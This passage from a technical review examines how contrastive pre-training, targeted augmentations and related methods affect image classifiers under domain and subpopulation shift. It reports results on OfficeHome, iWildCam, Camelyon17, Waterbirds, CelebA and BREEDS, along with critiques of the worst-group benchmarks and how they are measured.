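In a toy example, each input is a pair of numbers from one of two domains, and an encoder trained only on the first domain maps inputs to points on a circle. Wei and colleagues construct one encoder for weak augmentation and another for strong augmentation, both with the lowest possible contrastive loss on the first domain. With either encoder, a classifier fitted on the first domain is perfect there. On the second domain, it scores 0% with the weak-augmentation encoder and 100% with the strong-augmentation encoder, because strong augmentation connects inputs of the same class across the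 two domains. The 0% is a worst case, because training with weak augmentation doesn't determine where the encoder maps inputs from the second domain, and another encoder with the same loss could let the classifier label them correctly.

### What each part of the method contributed

Wei and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it with an ordinary classification loss plus three additions:

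- The first combines stronger colour distortion with positive pairs drawn from anywhere in the same class, including other styles.
- The second, called anchoring, replaces an image's positive partner half of the time with the representation that the original pre-trained network gives to the same image.
- The third is a small generative network that has to reconstruct the pre-trained network's features from those of the network being fine-tuned.

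They tested these on OfficeHome, which has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object in four styles. Each style served as the target in turn, and the table shows average target accuracy.

| Added to the baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% |
| Ordinary self-contrast (two augmentations of one image) | 68.9% |
| Cross-style pairs and stronger augmentation | 71.8% |
| Anchoring | 72.3% |
| Reconstruction | 72.0% |
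| Anchoring and reconstruction | 73.1% |
| All three, with standard augmentation | 73.0% |
| All three | 73.5% |

Ordinary contrastive training made the network worse. The 70.6% baseline matches the result listed for SWAD, an earlier method that looks for flat minima of the loss, while plain fine-tuning reached 67.6%. The full method's gain over plain fine-tuning is therefore larger than the gain from the three additions.

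Cross-style pairs seem to improve accuracy by strengthening α. When Wei and colleagues allowed only pairs from within one style, which strengthen ρ but not α, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.4%, slightly below the baseline. With only cross-style pairs, it was 71.9%.

But most of the improvement came from anchoring and reconstruction, which together account for 2.5 of the 2.9 points. Adding the cross-style pairs and stronger augmentation to them gained only 0.4, and changing the weights of the loss terms changed accuracy by about the same amount. Anchoring keeps fine-tuning from destroying connections between images that the pre-trained network learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, but it does not create new ones.

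To check that the pre-trained network has such connections, Wei and colleagues linked any two images of a class whose representations were closer than some threshold. They then found the smallest threshold that joined all the class's images into one connected graph, and measured how many standard deviations it lay above the average distance. On OfficeHome this was 0.49 for the pre-trained network and 2.85 after plain fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had left some images isolated from the rest of their class. The method considers one class at a time, so it can't measure whether the isolated images have moved towards the wrong class, which is what matters in the four-group model.

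How well anchoring works also depends on the anchor. A ResNet-18 reached 67.5% when anchored to its own pre-trained version, but only 62.6% when anchored to the larger ResNet-50.

### Stronger augmentation is not always better

Wei and colleagues used "stronger augmentation" to mean more colour distortion. It raised their method's accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5% but lowered that of plain fine-tuning from 67.6% to 66.8%. Distorting colour is reasonable when the domains are styles, but in general, a stronger augmentation can raise β and γ along with α. For example, a very small crop makes a clock photo look more like a clock sketch, but also more like a butterfly.

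*Connect Later* includes a related test on astronomical data, in which the network is pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of its input. Target accuracy was best with 60% of the input hidden, and hiding 90% gave no further improvement, though the differences were small. The suggested explanation is that very strong generic augmentation connects source and target examples indiscriminately, including those of different classes.

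### Targeted augmentations

A targeted augmentation changes only what differs between the source and the target. *Connect Later* proposes pre-training with generic augmentations, then fitting the classifier with targeted ones. The proposal was partly a response to iWildCam, a dataset on which contrastive pre-training hardly helped. The iWildCam task is to recognise 182 kinds of animal (or an empty scene) in photographs from 48 automatic cameras after training on labelled photographs from 243 others.

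The general recipe is to identify a property whose distribution differs between source and target, estimate its distribution in the target, and then alter source images so that the property takes values typical of the target. In practice this requires expertise:

- For iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species.
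- For Camelyon17, it varies the colours of the tissue stains, which differ between hospitals.
- For astronomical objects, it simulates moving the object further away. Labels exist mainly for bright, nearby objects, whereas most of the target objects are faint and distant.

The most elaborate augmentation is the astronomical one, which simulates moving an object to a different redshift. The expansion of the universe stretches light from distant objects by a factor of 1 plus the redshift. To move an object from redshift 0.2 to 0.5, the augmentation therefore stretches its times and wavelengths by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. It then dims the object, adds the telescope's noise and discards the result if the telescope could not have detected it.

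The table shows performance on the target. For iWildCam, this is the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

| Training | iWildCam (F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | Astronomical objects (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only, from scratch | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Generic pre-training, then fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% |
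| From scratch, with targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Generic pre-training and targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% |

On the astronomical task, combining pre-training with the targeted augmentation gained 18.6 points, more than the 12.9-point sum of their separate gains. On iWildCam, nearly all of the gain came from the targeted augmentation. Pre-training added 0.8 points, and the scores with and without it each had a confidence interval of ±0.7.

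The iWildCam result is weaker evidence against contrastive pre-training than it looks, because its encoder was trained on ImageNet and not on any images from the cameras. The theory covers only the Camelyon17 case, where the encoder was trained on unlabelled tissue images. The measured connections are also inconclusive. iWildCam violates the condition that β exceed γ, but its ratio of α to γ is 1.5, against 1.05 for Camelyon17, and that ratio had by far the larger exponent in Shen and colleagues' fit on DomainNet. Judged by α/γ alone, pre-training should have helped more on iWildCam than on Camelyon17.

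### Moving the labels instead of the connections

The targeted augmentation comes after pre-training, so it leaves α, β and γ unchanged in the graph the encoder learned from, but changes which parts of the graph have labels. *Connect Later* illustrates this with a variant of Shen and colleagues' example of two labelled source images and six target images. In the variant, each source image connects more strongly to target images of the wrong class.

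A linear head on contrastive features then misclassifies all six target images. Suppose a targeted augmentation can turn each of the two source images into one particular target image of the same class. Without pre-training, this corrects only those two target images, and the network may still misclassify the other four. With pre-training, the head in effect has labels for two target images, and the connections among the target images extend those labels correctly to the other four.

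As with the relabelled clocks, no single head on this representation can classify both the source and target images correctly. If the encoder is frozen, the augmented images therefore have to replace the original source images rather than supplement them. The real experiments avoided this problem by fitting a linear probe and then fine-tuning the whole network.

The approach has a practical advantage. One pre-trained encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own augmentation, and the two astronomical tasks in *Connect Later* shared one. (The second was predicting an object's redshift, where the combination reduced the error by 11% compared with pre-training alone.)

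### Mixing frequencies and pixels

Designing a targeted augmentation takes knowledge of the shift and sometimes extra data, such as outlines of the animals. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that instead takes the style from unlabelled target images.

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and its phase is its position. Outlines depend mostly on the phases, while overall colour, contrast and texture depend more on the amplitudes. Given a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, the method first mixes their amplitudes in part of the frequency range and keeps the source image's phases:

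$$A_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,A(x_1)+\lambda\,A(x_2)$$

Transforming back gives an image $x_f$ with the source's content and some of the target's style. Strong mixing can leave artefacts, so the method blends $x_f$ with a plain mixture of the two original images:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda_2)\,x_f+\lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1+\lambda_1 x_2\big]$$

For instance, with $\lambda_1=0.3$ and $\lambda_2=0.5$, the target image's pixels make up 15% of the new image. The new image keeps the source image's label.

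Wang and colleagues otherwise followed the procedure of *Connect Later*, including the final fine-tuning of the whole network. They added two datasets, one of bird calls recorded with different microphones and one of galaxies photographed by two telescopes.

| Augmentation when fine-tuning | iWildCam (F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | Bird calls (F1) | Galaxies (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 | 49.5% |
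| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 | 50.5% |
| Frequencies only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement came from mixing frequencies. Mixing pixels alone lowered scores on two of the four datasets, by more than 20 points on Camelyon17, but it helped on all four when combined with frequency mixing. The general recipe roughly matched the hand-designed augmentations, scoring slightly lower than *Connect Later* had reported on iWildCam (36.3 against 36.9) and slightly higher on Camelyon17.

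To explain the gains, Wang and colleagues estimated the connection strengths after augmentation in the same way as Shen and colleagues.

| Augmentation | iWildCam α/γ | iWildCam β/γ | Camelyon17 α/γ | Camelyon17 β/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 94.5 |
| RandAugment (generic) | 1.72 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hand-designed | 4.03 | 0.49 | 7.3 | 29.0 |
| Frequencies and pixels | 4.16 | 0.59 | 40.0 | 24.3 |

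On iWildCam, the targeted augmentations raise α/γ far more than the generic one does, as intended. But β remains smaller than γ with every augmentation, so even the methods that worked best violate Shen and colleagues' condition. The ratios on Camelyon17 are hard to interpret. The ratio of 40 has an error rate of 0.3% as its denominator, so a tiny change in that rate would change the ratio a lot. Varying the stain colours left α/γ almost unchanged but improved accuracy in *Connect Later* by 3.5 points. Pre-training also did not use the targeted augmentations, so these ratios describe the fine-tuning images and not the graph in the theorem.

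The method has two mixing strengths to tune. Changing them noticeably affected target performance but had fairly little effect on source performance, so they would be hard to choose well without target labels.

### Resampling groups before pre-training

An obvious remedy for a spurious attribute is to balance the groups in the pre-training data. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Views Can Be Deceiving* by training SimSiam from random weights on each benchmark's own images. They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe on labelled data with equal numbers from each group. The table shows how resampling the pre-training images changed worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

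| Pre-training data | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | Spurious CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the validation set's proportions | −1.7 | −8.7 | −3.8 | −8.3 | +3.0 |
| Large groups cut down | +0.3 | −10.6 | +3.9 | −14.4 | +0.5 |
| Small groups repeated | +4.1 | −5.3 | +2.7 | −19.4 | −0.3 |

(In Coloured MNIST the colour of a digit goes with its class, in Spurious CIFAR-10 it is the colour of added lines, and MetaShift contains cats that are usually indoors and dogs that are usually outdoors.)

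No strategy helped consistently, and the losses were larger than the gains. Equalizing group sizes by resampling does not prevent the problem in the clock graph either, because it does not affect how easily an augmentation changes the class or the attribute. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated that β is larger than α on all four datasets they measured. On Waterbirds, for example, β was 25.3% and α was 11.2%.

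Resampling also has drawbacks. Shrinking every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Repeating images from the smaller groups instead keeps the full training set but adds no new birds or backgrounds.

### Pruning late layers to create views

Hamidieh and colleagues proposed LateTVG, which changes the positive pairs without changing the images. It makes a copy of the encoder and sets the smallest weights in the copy's later layers to zero. One augmented version of an image goes through the normal encoder and the other through this pruned copy, and training pulls the two representations together. The method prunes a fresh copy after each pass through the data.

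The method assumes that later layers represent high-level properties, including spurious ones, and that pruning a network tends to hurt its performance most on rare examples. Rare images should then differ more between the two encoders, so the loss gives them more weight. This hypothesis is based on supervised networks, and the experiments don't test it separately. The method is meant to lower β and raise α in the representation without anyone having to name the spurious attribute.

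| Pre-training method | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | Spurious CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 77.5% | 80.7% | 42.3% | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| SimSiam with LateTVG | 83.1% | 83.1% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| SimCLR | 76.7% | 81.7% | 45.5% | 36.5% | 43.8% |
| SimCLR with LateTVG | 82.2% | 83.8% | 59.3% | 40.4% | 55.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all ten comparisons. These results use the best settings found, which gives LateTVG some advantage because it has two more settings to search over than its baselines (where pruning starts and how much it removes).

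LateTVG's gain of 8 to 12 points on Waterbirds is also less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary SimSiam encoder had learned almost nothing about birds. It averaged only about 51% over all the test images, and guessing would get 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had similar trouble on Waterbirds without ImageNet pre-training. CelebA is much larger, and the improvement there from 77.5% to 83.1% is probably the better guide to what LateTVG adds to an encoder that already works.

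Hamidieh and colleagues also tested LateTVG on Hard ImageNet, 15 ImageNet classes in which networks rely heavily on the object's surroundings. They covered the object in each test image with grey, reasoning that an encoder that relies on the object should do worse on these images. LateTVG lowered accuracy on the covered images by 2.1 to 10.9 points, depending on the settings, but it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered images by 1.5 to 11.1 points. With the strongest pruning, the two drops were nearly identical, which looks more like the result of a generally weaker encoder than of one that has stopped using the background.

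### Generating new backgrounds

If the background is known in advance to be the spurious attribute, image generators can now replace it. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used one network to find the object in each training image, a second to trace its outline and a third to paint new surroundings from a text description. For Waterbirds, they generated four versions of every image, two with water and two with land. They then used two different versions of the same bird, lightly augmented, as a positive pair in contrastive training.

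The four-group model predicts a large effect. Of the six ways to choose two of the four versions, four combine land with water. Without further augmentation, this gives α = 2/3, ρ = 1/3 and β = γ = 0. The attribute eigenvalue, ρ + β − α − γ, is then −1/3, and the class eigenvalue is 1. The ideal encoder would drop the background. However, these pairs only connect a bird with itself, so whether different waterbirds have similar representations still depends on the other augmentations and on the network.

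After this stage, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the original and generated images, finishing with group DRO. They started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8% |
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Without contrastive pairs | 89.6% |
| Without an ordinary training phase before group DRO | 87.7% |
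| Without lower learning rates for early layers | 85.8% |

The contrastive pairs added 2.9 points to the result from generated images and group DRO alone, but details of the fine-tuning mattered more. On Waterbirds, the full method was barely better than retraining only the head (DFR), which Yadav and colleagues list at 92.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4. The two methods were equally close on a fox-or-wolf task from the NICO++ dataset, at 87.4% and 87.3%. On MetaShift, the new method reached 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR and 78.3% for the best earlier method compared.

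The foxes and wolves are the more interesting test because the test images show them in autumn scenes and dim light, which were absent from the generated backgrounds. Invariance to four kinds of background apparently carried over partly to others, but the standard deviation of 3.8 points over three runs makes it hard to tell how much.

### Weighting pairs by the spurious attribute

Generating backgrounds is not much use for chest X-rays, where the spurious attribute may be a tube in the patient's chest. Collapsed lungs are often treated with such a tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. For problems like this, *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) weights positive pairs according to the spurious attribute.

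An expert first labels the attribute in a few images. The method averages the representations of the examples with each attribute value and gives every other image the value whose average is most similar. It then trains with a supervised contrastive loss that divides each image's positive partners into three sets:

| Set | Class | Patient | Spurious attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Different | 4 |
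| 2 | Same | Same | Same | 2 |
| 3 | Same | Different | Either | 1 |

If $P_k(i)$ is set $k$ for image $i$, $a_k$ its weight and $\ell_{i,p}$ the logarithm of the probability that the contrastive classifier assigns to partner $p$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{a_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\ell_{i,p}$$

Each set's weight is divided among its members, so a pair from a small set has much more weight. If a batch contains two partners in the first set and 100 in the third, each partner in the first set has 200 times the weight of each partner in the third. The first set contributes only to α, because its pairs have the same class and different attributes. Waterbirds has no patients, so bird species is used instead.

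Nadir and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, using CLIP for birds and a medical version of CLIP for X-rays. They trained only a small nonlinear network on the encoder's output, followed by logistic regression.

| Head on the frozen features | Waterbirds, worst group | Chest X-rays, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1% | 35.6% |
| Logistic regression with more weight on rare groups | 79.4% | 71.0% |
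| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% |

Giving rare groups more weight accounts for 35 of the 37 points gained on the X-rays, so the easily obtained estimates of the spurious attribute mattered more there than the new loss. The loss helped more on Waterbirds, where it added 7.7 points.

### What the methods require

The fixes differ in what one must know beforehand and in how their developers tested them.

| Method | Intended change | Group or attribute labels | Target images in training | Knowledge of the shift | Encoder when tested |
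|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-style pairs and anchoring (Wei and colleagues) | Higher α between source groups | None in the loss, but batches draw equally from each style | None | Little | Fine-tuned |
| Hand-designed augmentation (*Connect Later*) | Labelled images closer to the target | Sometimes, such as which camera took a picture | Unlabelled | Detailed | Fine-tuned |
| Frequency and pixel mixing (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled images closer to the target | Only source or target | Unlabelled | Little | Fine-tuned |
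| LateTVG (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Lower β, higher α | For balancing the probe's labels | All groups present | None for the encoder | Frozen, linear probe |
| Generated backgrounds (Yadav and colleagues) | Higher α, lower β | All training images | None beyond the training groups | That the background is spurious | Fine-tuned |
| SpurCon (Nadir and colleagues) | Higher α | A few examples | All groups present | Which attribute is spurious | Frozen, with a trained nonlinear layer |

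Only the two frozen encoders in the last column come close to the linear-probe setting in the theory, but their heads were trained on labelled images from every group, so those tests do not measure transfer from source labels alone. The experiments that withheld target labels all fine-tuned the encoder, which can improve or worsen how the representations are arranged. A cleaner test would pre-train encoders on Living-17 with and without one of these changes, freeze them, and fit an ordinary linear probe on the source breeds.

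## How robustness to subpopulation shift is measured

Living-17 suits such a test because its source and target images are ordinary photographs from one collection. Other benchmarks create their shifts differently, and several have faults that can change which method looks best.

### How BREEDS splits ImageNet

Santurkar and colleagues started from ImageNet's thousand classes and WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that links them. WordNet is a poor guide to appearance, since it lists both umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is also 25 times as large as its branch for cats. The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that classes at the same level are about equally specific. They then chose a level, drew the same number of ImageNet classes for each broader class, and split each set at random between source and target.

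| Task | Groups per class | Example class | Some source groups | Some target groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | Mammal | Siamese cat, tiger | Pug, llama |
| Entity-30 | 8 | Fruit | Strawberry, pineapple | Acorn, corn |
| Living-17 | 4 | Bear | Sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | Timepiece | Digital watch, stopwatch | Parking meter, digital clock |

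A random split makes some shifts much larger than others. The shift from black bears to brown bears is small, but training on strawberries and pineapples gives a classifier little basis for labeling acorns as "fruit". In the experiments, the loss of accuracy varied widely between classes.

To check that the tasks are possible, Santurkar and colleagues showed people 20 source images from each of two unnamed classes and asked them to sort new images into the two groups. People did only slightly worse on target images than on source images, and on Living-17 and Entity-30 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than people on source images but worse than people on target images.

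On the full tasks, where accuracy usually dropped by more than 30%, networks that did better on the source usually kept a larger share of their accuracy on the target. Training on adversarially altered images, or on images with random patches erased, raised the ratio of target to source accuracy by a few percentage points at most. This ratio can favour a weak network, since one that falls from 50% to 40% keeps a larger share of its accuracy than one that falls from 80% to 60%.

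Later scores on Living-17 depend heavily on what they measure. HaoChen and colleagues' PFA head classified 72.0% of target images correctly, and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder classified 75.1% correctly. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on the worst group, which was 27.7% for ordinary training and 33.1% for the best method. Living-17 has no attribute labels in this comparison, so the groups are presumably the 17 classes. With 1,700 test images, each class has about 100, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of almost 5 points. The best method's lead of 5.4 points is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, although testing all the methods on the same images removes some of the noise.

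### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that help with one kind of subpopulation shift also help with others. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features, which define the class $y$, and an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

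The first factor should stay the same when the mixture of groups changes. The second can mislead a classifier about the attribute, and the third can mislead it about how common the class is. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds have a land background, compared with 74% of all birds. If we leave out the core features, the second factor is 0.05/0.74, so a land background divides the estimated probability of a waterbird by about 15.

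Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. In one experiment, they balanced the groups in the training data for either the encoder or the head. When group labels were missing, they balanced the classes instead. The table shows how this changed worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

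| Type of shift | Training data | Balanced encoder | Balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one class | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The last row is the closest to linear transferability, and neither change helped. Rebalancing the source labels gives the head no information about where the encoder has placed the missing groups. But these encoders were not trained contrastively on unlabelled target images, so the result does not rule out transfer under the theory's conditions.

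### Different benchmarks favour different methods

A method can rank first on one dataset and below ordinary training on another. The next table shows worst-group accuracy when no method had attribute labels for training or model selection.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Living-17 | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
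| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

(JTT trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong.)

DFR has the highest average, largely because of its lead on Waterbirds, but it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI and Living-17. Someone who tested only on Waterbirds would overestimate how much DFR helps elsewhere.

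The labels available for tuning matter too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists JTT at 81.5% on CelebA, 33 points above its score in the table. Models in that comparison were selected by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, which probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

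### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues found that class labels can partly substitute for these labels. On six datasets, they compared several criteria for when to stop training with an oracle that picked the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points relative to the oracle, and by 30.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, lowered it by an average of 1.8 points.

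Worst-class accuracy is still a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. The hypothetical bird classifier that got 40% of waterbirds on land right would have a worst-class accuracy of 94%, because most waterbirds are on water. But a criterion for selecting models only has to rank them correctly, and worst-class accuracy can do this if the neglected groups belong mainly to a neglected class. On MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, selecting models by worst-class accuracy was only 0.4 points better than selecting them by overall accuracy.

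Neither criterion helps much when whole groups are missing from the validation set, because source accuracy can be perfect whether the layout is aligned, displaced or flipped.

Choosing an encoder before refitting its head can also go wrong, because an encoder with a poor original head may perform best after refitting. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves encoders from several stages of training, fits a group-balanced head to each, and only then compares their worst-group accuracy on validation data. The full method, which also changes how the encoder is trained, averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the best comparable method. The earlier scores came from other publications with their own protocols, so the method may not account for the whole gain. It also requires validation labels for every group, which a test of linear transferability would have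 to withhold.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, which is how often a model is correct when it predicts a particular class. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

This can happen on CelebA's test set, which has 180 blond men and 7,535 men with other hair colours. Suppose a new head raises accuracy from 50% to 90% for the blond men and lowers it from 99% to 95% for the others. Worst-group accuracy improves by 40 points, provided the women's groups are above 90%. But the head mislabels 377 men as blond, up from 75, so only 30% of the men it labels blond are blond, down from 54%. In a medical test, a similar change could mean many more false alarms.

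Adjusted accuracy, the plain average over groups, has the opposite weakness. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, used it to ask whether balanced training data are always best. In their model, an image has a class feature and an attribute feature, both with Gaussian noise. If the two features are equally easy to read and a head gives the attribute τ times the weight of the class, then with their settings and equally common classes, accuracy is

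$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2(1+\tau)}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{2(1-\tau)}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

for agreeing and conflicting groups respectively, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Balanced data lead to τ = 0 and an accuracy of 92.1% in every group.

Pan and colleagues calculated adjusted accuracy for 117,649 different mixtures of the four groups, and a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%. They conclude that many imbalanced mixtures are nearly as good as a balanced one. But a head with τ = 0.1 also has an adjusted accuracy of 91.8%, with only 89.7% on conflicting groups. Its average has fallen by 0.3 points and its worst-group accuracy by 2.4. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, adjusting the mixture to improve either measure gave similar results, so the difference between the measures may often be small in practice. Reporting every group's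 accuracy would show when the worst group has fallen further than the average.

### When the number of groups grows

Real populations can have many more groups than Waterbirds or CelebA. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) provides larger tests, made by redrawing photographs in 20 styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. The photographs come from 12 image collections, with 20 classes taken from each. Each combination of class and style is a group, so there are 400 groups per collection and 4,800 in total.

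One set of tests for spurious correlation used $K$ classes and $K$ styles, and paired each class with one dominant style. The training set kept all the images in the $K$ groups that combine a class with its dominant style, but only a fraction μ of the images in each of the other $K(K-1)$ groups. The validation and test sets were balanced. The tests compared seven methods on eight datasets, with $K$ between 2 and 12.

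As $K$ grew, worst-group accuracy approached zero on some of the harder collections while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Part of this decline is a statistical effect of taking the minimum over more groups. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 20 test images. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 70% with four groups and about 55% with 144.

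This noise also makes worst-group accuracy less useful for tuning. Mussard and colleagues propose tuning on the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups instead. On a collection of textures, they used the three worst groups to tune a method that trains on equal numbers of images from each group. This gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning on the single worst group whenever $K$ was at least 4. At $K=8$, even tuning on ordinary accuracy worked slightly better than tuning on worst-group accuracy.

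The ranking of methods changed with both $K$ and μ. Methods that use group labels had their largest advantage when the bias was strong. At $K=12$, no method without group labels significantly outperformed ordinary training on any of the eight collections. Mussard and colleagues suggest that training on more varied data naturally reduces reliance on style.

There is a simpler possible explanation. If the dominant groups are equally large, the share of training images outside them is

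$$\frac{(K-1)\mu}{1+(K-1)\mu}$$

With μ = 10%, the share of examples outside the dominant groups is 9% for two classes and 52% for twelve. The spurious correlation becomes much weaker as $K$ grows, even though each dominant group is still ten times as large as any other group of its class. An experiment that held this share constant would separate the effect of diversity from that of weaker bias.

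### When the rare group itself changes

Most group benchmarks change the proportions of the groups between training and test, but not the kinds of image within each group. Jo and colleagues changed the kinds of image within the rarest group. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test. In their version of CelebA, blond men never wear glasses in training and always wear them in the test.

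The CelebA change had the larger effect on worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Original CelebA | With the changed group |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA, which trains on mixtures of images | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, with its head fitted on training images | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE, which starts from balanced data and adds more | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

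Ordinary training reached 47.7% on the original CelebA. Jo and colleagues did not test it on the changed version, so it is uncertain how much of the other methods' advantage over ordinary training was lost. One likely reason for the drop is that the changed training data has no blond men with glasses, which makes glasses a second spurious attribute.

Their own method extends group DRO. If $z(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$ and $\ell$ the loss, it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss,

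$$\max_{q}\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\left[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell(z',y)\right]$$

The outer maximum puts the weight on the worst group, as in group DRO. The inner maximum moves each representation a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, so the head has to be right in a small region around each representation. Smaller groups get larger regions. In the original Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This helped on CelebA, but the method still lost 18 points. The method also trains the whole network with group labels, so it doesn't show how a probe on a frozen encoder would respond.

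### Label errors in Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, group DRO appeared to improve from 90.6% to 91.7% when the rare group changed. This was because the original dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds: western wood-pewees, eastern towhees and western meadowlarks. Jo and colleagues had corrected these labels in their changed version.

With the same correction to the original dataset, group DRO scored 94.1%, so the change in the rare group actually lowered its score by 2.4 points. The paper's own method fell from 95.1% to 93.7%.

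The two methods differed by only 0.2 points before the correction, which raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points. Small differences between published Waterbirds results may therefore depend more on how methods treat three mislabelled species than on how they handle backgrounds. The labelling error affects worst-group accuracy most, because mislabelled birds on land fall into the smallest group, where a classifier loses points for recognising them correctly.

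### Current encoders

Many current image encoders are not contrastive, and their pre-training data often include the benchmark's test groups. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a vision transformer of the same name with 6.7 billion parameters. The model learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself and to predict the representations of hidden patches. Its loss uses no negative pairs, although a small extra term spreads apart the representations within a batch.

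Siméoni and colleagues selected most of the training images from about 17 billion posted on Instagram. In a shorter training run, they compared ways of selecting the images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

| Pre-training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8% | 70.3% |
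| Balanced by clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Similar to chosen datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Choosing images similar to existing datasets raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet. Clustering raised it by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. A larger gain in source accuracy therefore did not bring a matching gain under shift.

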